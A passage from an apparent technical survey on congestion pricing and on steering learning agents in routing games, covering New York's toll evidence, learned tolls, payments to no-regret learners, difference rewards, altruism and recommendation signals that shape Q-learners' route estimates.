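A minute of delay may matter more to a plumber on the way to an emergency than to someone on the way to a park. Such differences can change the ranking of outcomes. Suppose a quarter of the players on the two roads value a unit of time at 4 and the rest value it at 1. At equilibrium they all still take the second road, because it is quicker for everyone.

| Arrangement | Share on the road that takes x | Average latency | Average cost of time in money |
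|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 1 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Latency optimum, only low-value players on the slow road | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.50 |
| Latency optimum, high-value players on the slow road | 0.75 | 0.94 | 2.06 |
| Lowest cost in money | 0.375 | 1.08 | 1.36 |

Both versions of the latency optimum put the same traffic on each road, but one has a lower total monetary cost than the equilibrium and the other has a higher one. The arrangement with the lowest monetary cost has a higher average latency than the equilibrium, because it slows down many players who place a low value on their time to speed up a few who place a high value on theirs.

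*Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (Su, Mehr and Sastry, 2026) models a related problem, in which people value destinations differently. Traffic counts again don't determine welfare, because they don't show who goes where. For any given traffic, finding the best assignment of people to destinations is a problem in optimal transport, the branch of mathematics that studies how to match one distribution to another at the best total value.

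In one example, 9 units of travellers choose between two destinations, and each traveller values each destination at between 0 and 3. At equilibrium, 0.5 units go to the first destination and 8.5 to the second. Total welfare is highest when 2 units go to the first destination, and total latency is lowest when 1.95 units do. These two splits are nearly the same, and moving from one to the other changes total latency by only about 0.025.

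Choosing the right 2 units of travellers matters more. If the planner picked them at random instead of choosing those who most prefer the first destination, total welfare would fall by about 3.3, although latency would be the same. Su and colleagues show that marginal-cost prices can produce the best assignment, because each traveller then decides whether a destination is worth its price. Their pricing result assumes that a unit of delay is equally bad for everyone, so it doesn't cover the plumber's case.

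On the two roads, a toll of 1.125 on the second road minimizes the total cost in money. For players with a high value of time, the cost falls from 4 to 2.625, including the toll. For players with a low value of time, it rises from 1 to 1.5 on either road. Sharing the toll revenue equally among all players reduces this to 1.08, which is still more than they paid before the toll. Giving all the revenue to the players with a low value of time would reduce their cost to 0.94 and make everyone better off than at the equilibrium without the toll, but the planner would have to know who those players were.

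Weighting minutes by money also raises a moral objection. People with higher incomes can pay more to save a minute, so the weights favour them even when a delay does more harm to someone poorer. Weighting every minute equally avoids this, but counts a minute's delay in an emergency the same as a minute's delay on an outing. *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2002) combines the two approaches by letting players trade time against money at different rates while evaluating the traffic by total unweighted travel time.

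Ater, Ross, Shany and Vasserman ran an experiment in Israel with nearly 10,000 volunteers to test how real drivers differ, according to Market Business News' *Travel choices and toll revenue shape the gains from congestion pricing*. After six months of monitoring, the volunteers faced charges that varied by time and place. The charges came out of a budget, and the volunteers could keep whatever was left as cash. Drivers with flexible schedules or good public transport adjusted more easily than others.

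In the researchers' model of the region around Tel Aviv, the charges raised enough revenue to compensate everyone they made worse off. When all the revenue was returned, the welfare gain was comparable to that from adding a lane to every highway, before construction costs. These results are simulated, and the experiment overlapped with the pandemic.

### People who aren't on the road

Emissions, noise and danger also affect people who aren't travelling. If each trip in the one-road example caused 0.4 of harm to others, the best share of travellers would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. The toll would have to rise to 0.8, half for delay and half for the harm. Average latency also doesn't reflect where the traffic goes. A shortcut past people's homes can make every driver faster, even if the residents lose more than the drivers gain.

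### New York's toll by each standard

New York charges drivers to enter one zone and leaves the surrounding roads untolled, apart from existing bridge and tunnel tolls. According to *For Whom the Bridge Tolls*, ideal pricing would require detailed information about each driver's routes and emissions, which is usually too costly to collect. A zone charge is simpler, but it can't distinguish well between trips that cause different amounts of harm and may push traffic onto roads outside the zone.

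Officials often cite the number of vehicles entering the zone. According to Mass Transit's *NYC marks one year of congestion pricing with faster travel, cleaner air* (2026), the city's transit authority, the MTA, reported 11 per cent less traffic and 27 million fewer entries in the first year. *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (2026) estimates a much larger drop, about 40 per cent, but the estimate is too uncertain to support a formal welfare analysis. Even an exact count wouldn't show whether welfare rose, because the trips that disappeared might have been worth more than the time saved.

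Speed is a closer measure of average latency. Cook and colleagues found that the toll made traffic in the zone 11 per cent faster over the whole period. Trips into the zone became only 3.7 per cent faster overall, because much of each trip takes place outside it. Trips completely outside the zone became 0.4 to 1.9 per cent faster, so there was little sign that drivers avoiding the toll had slowed everyone else down.

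Other measures look less impressive. A Regional Plan Association report, covered in The Straits Times' *NYC taxis and buses pick up speed with congestion pricing toll*, found that taxi speeds rose only 1.4 per cent over the previous year. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) found that the city's yellow-taxi indicator had fallen by October 2026. These figures compare speeds before and after the toll, while Cook and colleagues estimate the difference the toll made. A toll can help even while traffic gets slower, if speeds would have dropped further without it. This is plausible because taxi speeds had been falling since 2021.

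The finding most relevant to the worst off is that the toll reduced extreme delays. But Cook and colleagues measured delays on roads, not over each person's whole trip, and the finding doesn't account for the burden of the toll itself.

Draft slides for the same study, *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, come closest to measuring users' surplus. In them, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues value each hour saved at $40 and assume that drivers get none of the revenue back. The figures are daily totals for private cars, from which the time saved per trip can be calculated.

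| | Tolled trips | Untolled trips |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trips | 274,000 | 27.3 million |
| Hours saved | 12,780 | 89,930 |
| Time saved per trip | 2.8 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Average toll | $7.90 | none |
| Change in users' surplus | −$1.7 million | +$3.6 million |

Drivers as a group gain about $1.9 million a day, but those who pay the toll lose on average. They would break even only if they valued their time at $169 an hour.

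These totals leave out people who gave up their trips. Each of them lost at most about the toll, since they could have paid it and driven as before. With 73,000 fewer entries a day, as the MTA reports, their combined loss would be at most about $0.6 million a day, too small to turn the overall gain into a loss. The tiny time savings on untolled trips are a larger source of uncertainty. Gizmodo reports that these add up to 461,000 hours a week, while the figures in the slides work out to about 630,000. With Gizmodo's figures for both tolled and untolled trips and the tolls in the slides, the overall gain would be about half as large.

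The toll is a transfer, so total welfare is the value of the time saved, about $4.1 million a day at $40 an hour, minus the value lost with abandoned trips and the cost of running the scheme. The more than $550 million that the toll raised in its first year is not itself a welfare gain. It pays for public transport, which may be worth more or less to passengers than it costs, and drivers who never use public transport get nothing back. Ren, Ji and Chow (2025) study which groups and regions lose most, and how better transit could compensate them, in *Distributional welfare impacts and compensatory transit strategies under NYC congestion pricing*.

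The evidence on air pollution conflicts. Mass Transit cites a Cornell study that found a 22 per cent drop in particulate pollution in the zone after six months, but Cook and colleagues found no detectable effect on fine particles. Warren (2026), in *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds*, reports that the city's Health Department also concluded that the toll had made no difference to air quality, and found no increase in pollution near major highways outside the zone. Spangler (2026), in *After 1 year, congestion pricing in Manhattan did not significantly improve air*, reports that almost none of the changes the city measured were statistically significant. A large improvement in local air therefore looks unlikely, although the city's monitoring doesn't cover greenhouse gases.

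The evidence that people outside the traffic benefit is stronger for emergency care. *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* compares ambulance trips on either side of the zone's boundary, before and after the toll began, using about 1.6 million incidents. Ambulance travel times fell by 63 to 70 seconds, or 5 to 6 per cent, with little sign that delays had moved to neighbouring areas. That minute can be worth far more to a patient in cardiac arrest than it would be at the $40 an hour used to value drivers' time.

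## How can a designer steer learners by changing their rewards?

The marginal-cost toll on a link is x · ℓ′(x), so to set it a designer has to know how steeply delay rises with traffic. Most designers don't know this in advance. They can try to learn it from how traffic responds to tolls, or pay learners to change their behaviour. A designer who builds the learners can also give them a different goal from the start.

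### Learning a toll from its effects

Cui and colleagues study a designer who knows none of the latency functions and wants to minimize total latency, excluding tolls. In each round, the designer announces a toll for every link, which may depend on the traffic on that link. The players then settle at equilibrium, and the designer sees the traffic and delay on each link.

The designer never observes the slope of a road's delay directly, but can work it out from two similar equilibria. With the two roads whose delays are 1.5 and x, a toll of 0.51 on the second road leaves 99 per cent of the players there, with a delay of 0.99. A toll of 0.52 leaves 98 per cent, with a delay of 0.98. Delay and share fall by the same amount, so the slope is 1, and the marginal-cost toll at a share of 0.99 is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99.

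This can go wrong in two ways. First, traffic may not move at all. Any toll below 0.5 leaves everyone on the second road, so the designer learns nothing from raising it from 0.2 to 0.3. The algorithm therefore calculates the toll at which players become indifferent, here 0.5, and goes slightly beyond it. Second, traffic may move too far. If both roads took a constant 1, the smallest toll on one would empty it. Cui and colleagues prevent this by adding a small charge that rises with traffic, so players have less reason to leave a road as others leave it.

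The designer records the estimated toll at a grid of traffic levels and joins the points with straight lines. The designer stops searching when no plausible toll on the links that are still uncertain would change the traffic flow.

The number of rounds is of order βF²/ε, where F is the number of links, ε is the permitted excess of total latency over the optimum, and β limits how abruptly delays can change with traffic. This bound doesn't depend on the number of routes, which can grow exponentially with F, but it is still large. For the five links of the Braess network, with β = 1 and ε = 0.05, the explicit version of the bound is 6,000 rounds, with up to two toll schedules in each. At one schedule a day, 6,000 rounds would take at least 16 years. This is a worst case, and a real search could end much sooner.

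The designer must also know β, and the players must reach equilibrium after every change. The second condition is hard to meet because some learners never reach equilibrium. Cui and colleagues leave to future work games with finitely many players and learners whose only guarantee is that they have no regret.

### Charging after the trip

In Ramos, da Silva and colleagues (2020), *Toll-based reinforcement learning for efficient equilibria in route choice*, the designer knows more about the roads and the learners do the rest. Suppose the delay on each link is a fixed travel time plus a term that rises with the p-th power of traffic. The marginal-cost toll is then

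p × (actual travel time − travel time on an empty road).

A navigation device can calculate this toll without knowing how many other drivers there are. If p = 4 and a trip that takes 20 minutes on empty roads takes 26, the toll is 4 × 6 = 24 minutes. The Q-learner adds the toll to its travel time and uses the sum to update its estimate for the route. The target is again the lowest average latency. The designer must know p and the empty-road times.

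Because drivers pay the toll after the trip, it reflects the traffic on that trip. Ramos and colleagues compare this with tolls based on the previous day's traffic, using an example with ten drivers and a road like the bridge described earlier. If 6, 10 and 5 drivers use the road on three successive days, the tolls after each trip are 6, 10 and 5. Tolls based on the day before, starting from zero, would be 0, 6 and 10, so drivers would pay most on the third day, when traffic was at its optimum. The disadvantage of charging afterwards is that drivers don't know the toll when they choose a route.

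Ramos and colleagues claim to prove that these learners converge to the average-latency optimum. The argument has a gap. It relies on each learner trying every route infinitely often, but the exploration rate is multiplied by a fixed factor each round, usually 0.999. A learner with that factor explores only about 1,000 times in total. Its learning rate also shrinks, so its estimates can stop changing while they are still wrong.

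The simulations are better evidence. Ramos and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds on each of 15 networks. Average travel time ended within about 0.2 per cent of the optimum with tolls and about 9.3 per cent above it without them. They report this as a 9.1 per cent cut in congestion, but 9.1 is the difference between those two percentages, both measured relative to the optimum. Travel time itself fell by nearer 8 per cent on average.

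Most of that gain comes from artificial networks. Eleven of the fifteen networks are extensions of the Braess network. On the models of Anaheim, Sioux Falls and eastern Massachusetts, tolls cut travel time by 0.7 to 2.2 per cent. All the drivers also value time equally, so the results provide little evidence about drivers who would pay different amounts to save a minute.

### Paying learners to reach a better equilibrium

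Payments can be useful when a game has a good equilibrium that learners don't find. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) considers a mediator who watches the players and can give them money but never take it. In the basic version, the mediator is given a target, which must be a pure equilibrium. The mediator knows the game but assumes nothing about the players except that they have no regret in the long run.

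The three-player game that Koutsoupias and Christodoulou used shows how changing rewards can steer learners. Each player has a latency of 5 if everyone takes the long option and 2 if everyone takes the short one, and both outcomes are equilibria. If the other two players take the long option, a player has a latency of 5 with either option. In every other case, the short option is faster by at least 2. A small bonus δ for the short option therefore makes it strictly better whatever the others do.

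Each time a player takes the long option, it now gives up at least δ, so its share of rounds on the long option is at most its average regret divided by δ. Suppose average regret after T rounds is 1/√T, and the mediator sets δ at T^(−1/4). Then the average payment and the share of rounds on the long option are both at most T^(−1/4). Over 10,000 rounds, the bonus is 0.1 and each player takes the long option at most 10 per cent of the time. Over 160,000 rounds, these figures fall to 0.05 and 5 per cent.

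Zhang and colleagues prove this rate for pure equilibria in any game where players choose once per round. In general, the mediator must also compensate players for harm caused by others who leave the target. Once everyone plays the target, the mediator pays only the small bonus.

The average payment per round can approach zero as the game gets longer, but no fixed budget is enough for games of every length. If a player loses reward by leaving a bad equilibrium, a fixed budget can cover that loss for only a limited number of rounds. Players could collect the payments until the budget ran out and then return to the bad equilibrium without regret.

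Vanishing payments also can't hold players at an outcome that isn't an equilibrium. When 100 players split evenly between the two outer routes of the Braess network, any one of them can save 0.49 by switching to the route that uses the connecting link. A mediator who can only pay would have to give each player at least 0.49 every round, or 49 per round in total, to prevent total latency from rising by 50. Charging is much more effective here, since a toll of 0.5 on the connecting link has the same effect and nobody pays it once the players have learned to stay off.

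*Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) extends steering to very large populations whose game the mediator doesn't know. In the long run, its method pays on average almost no more than a baseline that makes the target an equilibrium. For a target like the even split, however, the baseline itself would remain expensive.

In Zhang and colleagues' online version, the mediator starts with an objective, such as total payoff, instead of a fixed target, and finds the best equilibrium while steering players towards it. The rate slows to T^(−1/6). If the best equilibrium requires players to randomise, payments may not be enough, and the mediator must also recommend actions.

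### When the designer doesn't know how players learn

No-regret learners keep track of a long history, while people often rely on recent experience. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies players whose next strategy depends only on their current strategy and the rewards they face. The designer knows the game and has a finite list of possible learning rules that includes the one the players use.

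Their main example is a stag hunt, a game in which two players do best by hunting together but can gather food safely alone.

| | hunt | gather |
|---|---|---|
| hunt | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| gather | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Hunting earns a higher reward than gathering only if the other player hunts with probability above two thirds. Learners that start below this level tend to drift towards gathering. A subsidy of more than 2 for hunting makes it the better choice whatever the other player does. Once both players hunt more than two thirds of the time, learners that move gradually towards the better action will keep moving towards hunting without a subsidy.

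A temporary programme can therefore work for these learners, although no fixed budget works for every no-regret learner. The no-regret condition allows players to go back to gathering together after the money runs out, but players who follow this learning rule would keep hunting.

The designer gets only one run with the real players, so the early rounds have to steer the players while also revealing how they learn. The players' responses to the first payments show which learning rule they probably follow, and the designer adjusts later payments accordingly. Huang and colleagues prepare the whole strategy in simulations of every rule on the list. They choose the strategy with the best average score, calculated as the quality of the final outcome minus the payments.

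Suppose the list of candidate rules contains the true one, and some strategy works well enough for every rule on the list. Then the chosen strategy also approximately reaches the goal under every rule on the list. To guarantee this, the designer must give the final outcome a large weight relative to payments. The required weight grows with the number of players, rounds and candidate rules.

The Q-learners on the Braess network don't fit this model. Two of them can prefer the same route but have different estimates for the other routes, so they may respond differently to the same payment. A designer would have to model their Q-tables as well as their current choices.

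The designer also chooses the goal. In Huang and colleagues' method, the goal can be closeness to a chosen strategy or the players' total payoff, and it need not be an equilibrium. The method finds an affordable way to reach the goal, but it doesn't help the designer decide whether to target average latency or the latency of the worst-off players.

### Giving each agent a share of the group's goal

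The owner of a fleet or a computer network can choose what its agents try to achieve. In *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, Wolpert and Tumer (2002) ask what goal each router on a data network should have if the owner wants the lowest total cost for all packets.

A designer can reward every router with the negative of that total, so that an action raises a router's reward exactly when it helps the group. But the total also depends on what every other router does, so the reward gives a router little information about whether its own choice made a difference.

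Wolpert and Tumer instead reward each agent with the group's actual result minus the result with that agent's contribution removed. They call this the wonderful life utility, after the film in which a man sees the world as it would be without him. The agent's choice can't affect the subtracted result, so an action raises its reward exactly when it improves the group's result.

Suppose 99 players on the Braess network have fixed routes, 49 going up and 50 going down, and the last player chooses between up and cross. The table gives three costs that player could minimise.

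| Cost | Up | Cross |
|---|---|---|
| Own latency | 1.50 | 1.01 |
| Total latency of all players | 150.00 | 150.01 |
| Total latency minus the total without this player | 1.99 | 2.00 |

With the second or third cost, the player goes up. But if ten of the others start to cross, five from each road, the total for a player going up rises by 0.5, while the difference rises by 0.1. Because the others cause less noise in the difference, the player can detect the effect of its own choice more easily.

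The third cost is almost the same as latency plus the marginal-cost toll, which fits the similar results Ramos and colleagues got from difference rewards and tolls. Average travel times were within 0.3 per cent of the optimum with difference rewards and 0.2 per cent with tolls. But difference rewards usually require someone who can see the whole network, while the tolls require only local travel times.

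Wolpert and Tumer tested their method on networks with 5 to 18 routers against shortest-path routing, in which each router sends its packets along the lowest-cost path available. Costs were up to 32 per cent higher under shortest-path routing. In one network with four packets at a time, adding a link raised the average cost per packet from 72.0 to 87.4 under shortest-path routing, but only from 72.3 to 73.4 under their method.

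These results depended partly on help that a real router wouldn't have. In the main tests, the parameter that divides decisions between a simple learner and an algorithm with full knowledge of the network's loads was set to one half. Without this help, the learners did worse than shortest-path routing on the largest network. Wolpert and Tumer used the full-knowledge algorithm to imitate a better learner, and later Q-learning results suggest that better learners can succeed. Their own tests are stronger evidence for the choice of reward than for the ability of such simple learners to use it.

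### Why sharing the goal can make things worse

A complete altruist is a player who minimises total latency. A population of altruists reaches the average-latency optimum when there are very many small players and the latencies meet the usual conditions, but it can do worse than a selfish population when there are a few large players.

A designer can change the three-player game so that the delay on each g resource is half its number of users, leaving the h resources unchanged. The short option is then always faster for a selfish player, so selfish players reach the optimum, with a latency of 1.5 each and 4.5 in total.

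Suppose all three players are altruists and everyone takes the long option. Each has a latency of 4.5, for a total of 13.5. A player who switched to the short option would cut their own latency to 4 but add a combined 0.5 to the others' latencies, so the total would not change. Since no altruist can improve the total alone, they can remain at this total, which is three times the optimum. It falls only if at least two switch together.

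Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, prove that in congestion games with linear latencies, the worst-case ratio from the smoothness argument rises as players become more altruistic. However, when each player picks a single resource and all players have the same options, the bound for pure equilibria falls with altruism.

Marginal-cost tolls have the same weakness, because they make selfish players act like altruists. In the game above, the toll would be 2 on the long option and 2.5 on the short option after a single player switched to it. Both options would then cost 6.5, so selfish players could remain at a bad outcome they would leave without tolls.

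*Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019) shows that this is a general problem with finitely many players. With marginal-cost tolls, the best equilibrium is optimal, but the price of anarchy is worse than with no toll. This is consistent with the usual advice for busy roads, because on any fixed network marginal-cost tolls become optimal as the number of players grows. The general bound on the price of anarchy stays high because the worst-case networks change with the number of players.

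Better tolls exist for small numbers of players. *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (2021) gives taxes that lower the price of anarchy for linear latencies from 2.5 to 2.012. Designers can use the same approach for machines. Chandan and colleagues solve a linear program to find the utilities with the best worst-case guarantee, and these utilities need not add up to the group's welfare. A designer worried about bad equilibria may therefore do better by giving agents a goal that differs from the group's.

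Mixed populations can cause trouble even when every player is very small. Suppose two groups each make up one unit of traffic, and only the first is selfish. The first group can use road A, where a trip always takes 1, or road B, where it takes x when x units of traffic use the road. The second group can use road B or road C, where a trip always takes 1.5. If the second group were selfish too, it would all use B, the first group would use A, and every trip would take 1.

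If the second group becomes altruistic, its members leave B for C to reduce the delay they cause. The first group's players, who are still selfish, then move from A to B and fill it again. They still take 1, while the altruists take 1.5, so the average rises to 1.25. If the first group becomes altruistic too, its members stay on A, and three quarters of the second group can use B. The average then falls to about 0.97.

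Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, finds that the worst possible harm is greatest when exactly half the traffic is altruistic, and disappears as the altruistic share approaches zero or one. He studies series-parallel networks, which are made of roads joined end to end or side by side. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) gives a more favourable result for the same kind of network. The three-road example is also series-parallel, so any guarantee of improvement must depend on further conditions, such as all players having access to all roads. A city that programmed half its cars to be altruistic would therefore need to check which roads the other cars could use.

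### One learner that follows a different rule

Learners can reach the outcome with the highest total payoff without seeing each other's payoffs, if they all follow the right rule. Marden, Young and Pao published one such rule in 2014. In *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, Shah and Marden (2026) examine what happens if one player departs from it.

Each learner remembers an action and the payoff u it received, between 0 and 1, and is either content or discontent. The rule works as follows, with ε a small number:

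1. A content learner repeats its action and only very rarely tries another.
2. If its action or payoff changes, it accepts the new situation and stays content with probability ε^(1−u). Otherwise it becomes discontent.
3. A discontent learner acts at random and becomes content with the same probability, ε^(1−u).

A group settles only when everyone is content. If all are discontent, the chance that they all accept an outcome is the product of their individual chances, and this product is largest where total payoff is highest. The group therefore spends almost all its time at such an outcome as ε approaches zero.

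Shah and Marden illustrate the danger with a prisoner's dilemma.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.8 |
| B | 0.8, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

If both players follow the rule, they settle at A and A, for a total of 1. A selfish row player can keep the same rule but feed it false payoffs, treating 0.8 as 0.9, 0.5 as 0.02 and 0.2 as 0.01. The learners then maximise the sum of the false payoffs and the column player's real ones. That sum is highest when the row player chooses B and the column player chooses A. The row player gets 0.8, the column player gets nothing, and the real total falls to 0.8. The column player sees only its own payoffs, so it can't detect the deception.

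Shah and Marden also construct a rule that always brings a player who switches to it that player's own best outcome, if the others follow the original rule. The result holds in every game where any group of players can affect someone outside the group. They then prove that if a rule uses only a player's own actions and payoffs and always leads to the highest total payoff, some player in some such game gains by abandoning it.

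A deviating player can cause harm even with a simple strategy. If one player acts at random, the others never settle. If the row player in the prisoner's dilemma always chooses A, the column player learns to choose B, and the total is again 0.8.

The paper gives no upper bound on the lost welfare, which can be severe. The deviant's rule selects its own best outcome even if that adds 0.01 to its payoff and takes 0.9 from everyone else. On the Braess network, however, one deviant among 100 players would do little damage. Shah and Marden's formulas imply that the deviant would cross with a latency of 1.01 while the others stayed almost evenly split, raising total latency from 150 to 150.01. But every other player could gain nearly as much by crossing, and the paper covers only one deviant.

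The original rule would also be far too slow for such a group. A content learner tries another action with probability ε^c, where c must be at least the number of players. With 100 players, that probability is below 10⁻³⁰ per round even when ε = 0.5. Shah and Marden suggest that learners may need to communicate or coordinate to withstand a deviant.

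## Can recommendations alone steer learners, and at what cost?

Unlike a toll or a payment, a recommendation doesn't change what a trip costs, so it works only if the player has some reason to follow it.

### Why advice might change nothing

Suppose a mediator randomly picks an action for each player, using a joint distribution that everyone knows, and privately tells each player their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can lower their expected cost by disobeying, given what they were told and assuming the others obey.

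In some games, a mediator's recommendations can bring the average cost well below that of any equilibrium. *Convergence and Correlation in Large Games* (Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala, 2021) gives the example of a bar that people enjoy most when half the population is there. Staying at home costs 1. Going costs 2 if nobody else goes, nothing if half the population goes, and 2 again if everybody goes. At every equilibrium, each person's cost is 1. But a mediator can send everyone home with probability one third and otherwise send a random half of the population to the bar. People told to go know that the bar will be half full. People told to stay can't tell whether it is empty or half full. Both are equally likely, so going would cost them 1 on average, the same as staying. Everyone obeys, and the average cost falls to 2/3.

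This works because a bigger crowd can make the bar better, whereas more traffic on a road never makes anyone faster. Koessler and colleagues proved that in a congestion game with very many small players, every correlated equilibrium is a random mixture of Wardrop equilibria, all with the same latencies. A mediator therefore can't improve on equilibrium by any standard, whether average latency or the latency of the worst off.

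The proof uses the potential Φ. With very many small players, Φ is convex and rises with traffic on each route at a rate equal to that route's latency. If the recommendations sometimes produce traffic for which Φ is above its minimum, a player would have a shorter trip on average by ignoring them and picking a route at random, with probabilities equal to the route shares at the minimum. At least one fixed route must do as well as this random choice, so obeying the recommendations is not a best response.

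In the Braess network, if a share u of the players go up, each of them would save u by crossing. A player is told to go up only when u is positive, so a player who hears "up" always gains by crossing. If n of 100 players are told to go up, each would save (n − 1)/100 by crossing, so the mediator can keep at most one player on each outer route.

A few large players can change the result. Koessler and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz that a mediator can be very valuable in congestion games with finitely many players. This value disappears as every player becomes small. Koessler and colleagues also give an example meant to show that a mediator can help when two groups of drivers experience different delays on the same road. The example fails as printed because drivers told to take the congested road would have a delay of 2 when the other road takes 1.

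In the steering paper, Carissimo and colleagues object that if this theorem held for real traffic, route recommendations could not change anyone's route, although services like Google Maps clearly do. But the theorem assumes that players know the distribution of latencies they face, and drivers use navigation apps largely because they don't. A designer who can only send messages can therefore use drivers' mistaken beliefs about the routes, as Carissimo and colleagues do, or their real uncertainty about the state of the roads.

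### A signal as a row in the learner's table

They call their model the Learning Dynamics Manipulation Problem. The signal serves as the Q-learner's state, so its table has one row of route estimates for every signal that the recommender can send. Each round goes like this:

1. The recommender sends each learner one of m signals.
2. The learner looks at the row for that signal and takes the route with the highest estimate there, unless it explores.
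3. After the trip, the learner updates the estimate for that route in that row only.

The learner has no built-in tendency to follow recommendations. It has to learn which route works best when it receives each signal, and the best route for a signal labelled "up" may be "down". The learner keeps a separate set of beliefs about the routes for each signal, so the recommender's choice of signal determines which set the learner acts on and updates after the trip.

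The recommender's goal is to match a target, stated as a share of players for each route. Its reward in each round is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual shares P and the target shares P*,

D = Σₐ P(a) · log(P(a) / P*(a)),

which is zero when they match and positive otherwise. On the Braess network, the target is half up, half down and nobody crossing. This causes a technical problem that Carissimo and colleagues don't mention. The formula divides by the target share, which is zero for crossing, so the divergence is infinite as soon as anyone crosses. The reward is then the same for one crosser as for a hundred. The experiments aren't affected, because the algorithm works with the number of learners on each route and the results are measured as latency.

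Finding the best policy exactly is infeasible because, with 100 learners and three signals, there are 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) ways to assign signals in a single round. Carissimo and colleagues therefore design a rule of thumb, guided by two theorems and an observation.

The theorems concern which routes a recommender can make a learner take. A route is reachable if it has the highest estimate in at least one row, so adding rows never makes a reachable route unreachable. If a given route has a probability of at least p of having the highest estimate in each new row, the probability that it does so in none of m rows is at most (1 − p)ᵐ, which approaches zero as m grows. With p = 1/3, this bound is about 30 per cent for three rows and practically zero for 93.

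These theorems describe a learner's table at a single moment, so they don't show that a recommender can keep learners on a route. Getting them there once is easy, because with three random rows, 26 learners in 27 have at least one row in which going up or down looks best. Keeping them there is harder because every trip changes the table.

A learner that always receives the same signal always uses the same row, so it behaves like a learner without signals. To steer learners, the recommender therefore has to vary the signals, at least for a while.

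Carissimo and colleagues show this on the Braess network without its connecting link, where each of the two routes takes 1 plus the share of players on it. All 100 learners start with an estimate of −1.5 for both routes under both signals, and they take the upper route when the estimates are tied. If the signals are constant, everyone takes the upper route and finds that the trip takes 2, then takes the lower one and finds the same, and this pattern continues unless learners explore.

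Two rounds of signals are enough to fix this. First the recommender sends everyone signal 1. They all go up, and their estimate for up under signal 1 drops slightly. In the next round, the recommender sends signal 1 to half of them and signal 2 to the other half. The first half now go down. The other half go up, because their estimates under signal 2 are still tied. Every trip takes 1.5, exactly as the learners expected, and the recommender can keep the signals constant from then on. The even split is an equilibrium on this network, so the learners only needed help choosing different routes.

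### Making the crossing route look slow

With the connecting link, learners have a reason to leave the even split, and the recommender has to work against what they would otherwise learn. Its algorithm first lists the routes that it can make each learner take. It then fills the targets for up and down with learners it can send that way, choosing signals that will raise their estimates for those routes. The remaining learners will cross whatever signal they receive, so the recommender sends them the one under which the coming trip will most lower their estimate for crossing.

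As an illustrative example, suppose a learner with a learning rate of 0.1 has two rows of estimates, one for each signal, A and B, and crosses under either signal. Currently, 90 per cent of players are crossing, so the trip will take 1.9. The estimate for crossing would fall by 0.042 under signal A but by only 0.030 under signal B, so the recommender sends A.

| | up | down | cross | Learner's choice |
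|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A before the trip | −1.50 | −1.60 | −1.48 | cross |
| Row A after the trip | −1.50 | −1.60 | −1.522 | up |
| Row B, unchanged | −1.70 | −1.70 | −1.60 | cross |
| Actual reward at the even split | −1.50 | −1.50 | −1.00 | cross |

The recommender can now make this learner go up by sending A. If it does the same with enough others, traffic approaches the even split. The up route then takes 1.5, which confirms the learner's estimate. Crossing would take only about 1, but the learner still expects it to take 1.522 and has no reason to try it.

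Exploration can undo this. If the learner crossed under signal A at the even split while exploring, its estimate for crossing would rise to about −1.47, and it would prefer to cross again. The recommender would then have to use another row or arrange another bad trip.

### What the simulations found

Carissimo and colleagues ran their main experiments with 100 to 900 learners and 3 to 93 signals. The learners had a learning rate of 0.1 and ignored future rewards. Each simulation lasted 10,000 rounds, with an exploration rate that decayed to zero. The researchers averaged 40 runs for each combination of settings and compared the optimised signals with random signals and with no signals.

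| Signals | Where average latency ends up |
|---|---|
| Random, 3 signals | at the equilibrium level of 2 |
| None | below 2, but above the optimum |
| Optimised, 3 signals | about the same as with none, reached slightly sooner |
| Optimised, 93 signals | very close to the optimum of 1.5 |

The results depended heavily on the number of signals and little on the number of learners. With three signals, one for each route, the recommender resembles an ordinary navigation service, and in these runs learners did almost no better with it than by themselves. The large improvement required dozens of signals that don't stand for routes. Carissimo and colleagues suggest imagining that each driver sees a colour.

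One possible explanation is that more signals spread a learner's experience more thinly. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner sees each of 93 signals about 108 times on average, so it learns less about what each one means. But random signals spread experience just as thinly and gave the worst results throughout, so the timing of the signals must matter as well. Learners without signals beat the equilibrium by abandoning the crossing route in large groups. Random signals probably do harm because learners acting on different rows at the same time are less likely to leave together.

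Because the exploration rate decays, the final result looks more secure than it would be if learners kept exploring. By the end, learners try crossing only when their tables rate it highest, so nothing corrects the false estimates. Carissimo and colleagues varied the exploration rate in additional simulations with three signals and a learning rate of 0.01. Their algorithm usually still had the lowest latency, but they don't report such a test for 93 signals.

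The recommender also has access to every number in every learner's table, which amounts to 251,100 estimates for 900 learners and 93 signals. Carissimo and colleagues call this assumption "God-like" and accept that it won't hold in practice, but they argue that real services also model their users, often by grouping similar people. Grouping might predict which route people prefer, but the algorithm requires knowing how each user would respond to each of many signals.

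All the simulations use the Braess network or its two-route version. Carissimo and colleagues argue that the number of users matters more in practice than the size of the network, and that a larger network wouldn't add much. This conclusion seems hasty, because drivers on a larger network have different destinations and many more routes, and a signal that helps on one road can send traffic to another. The case for steering by signals alone therefore depends on a small network and a recommender with perfect knowledge of its users.

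### Who benefits from the mistake

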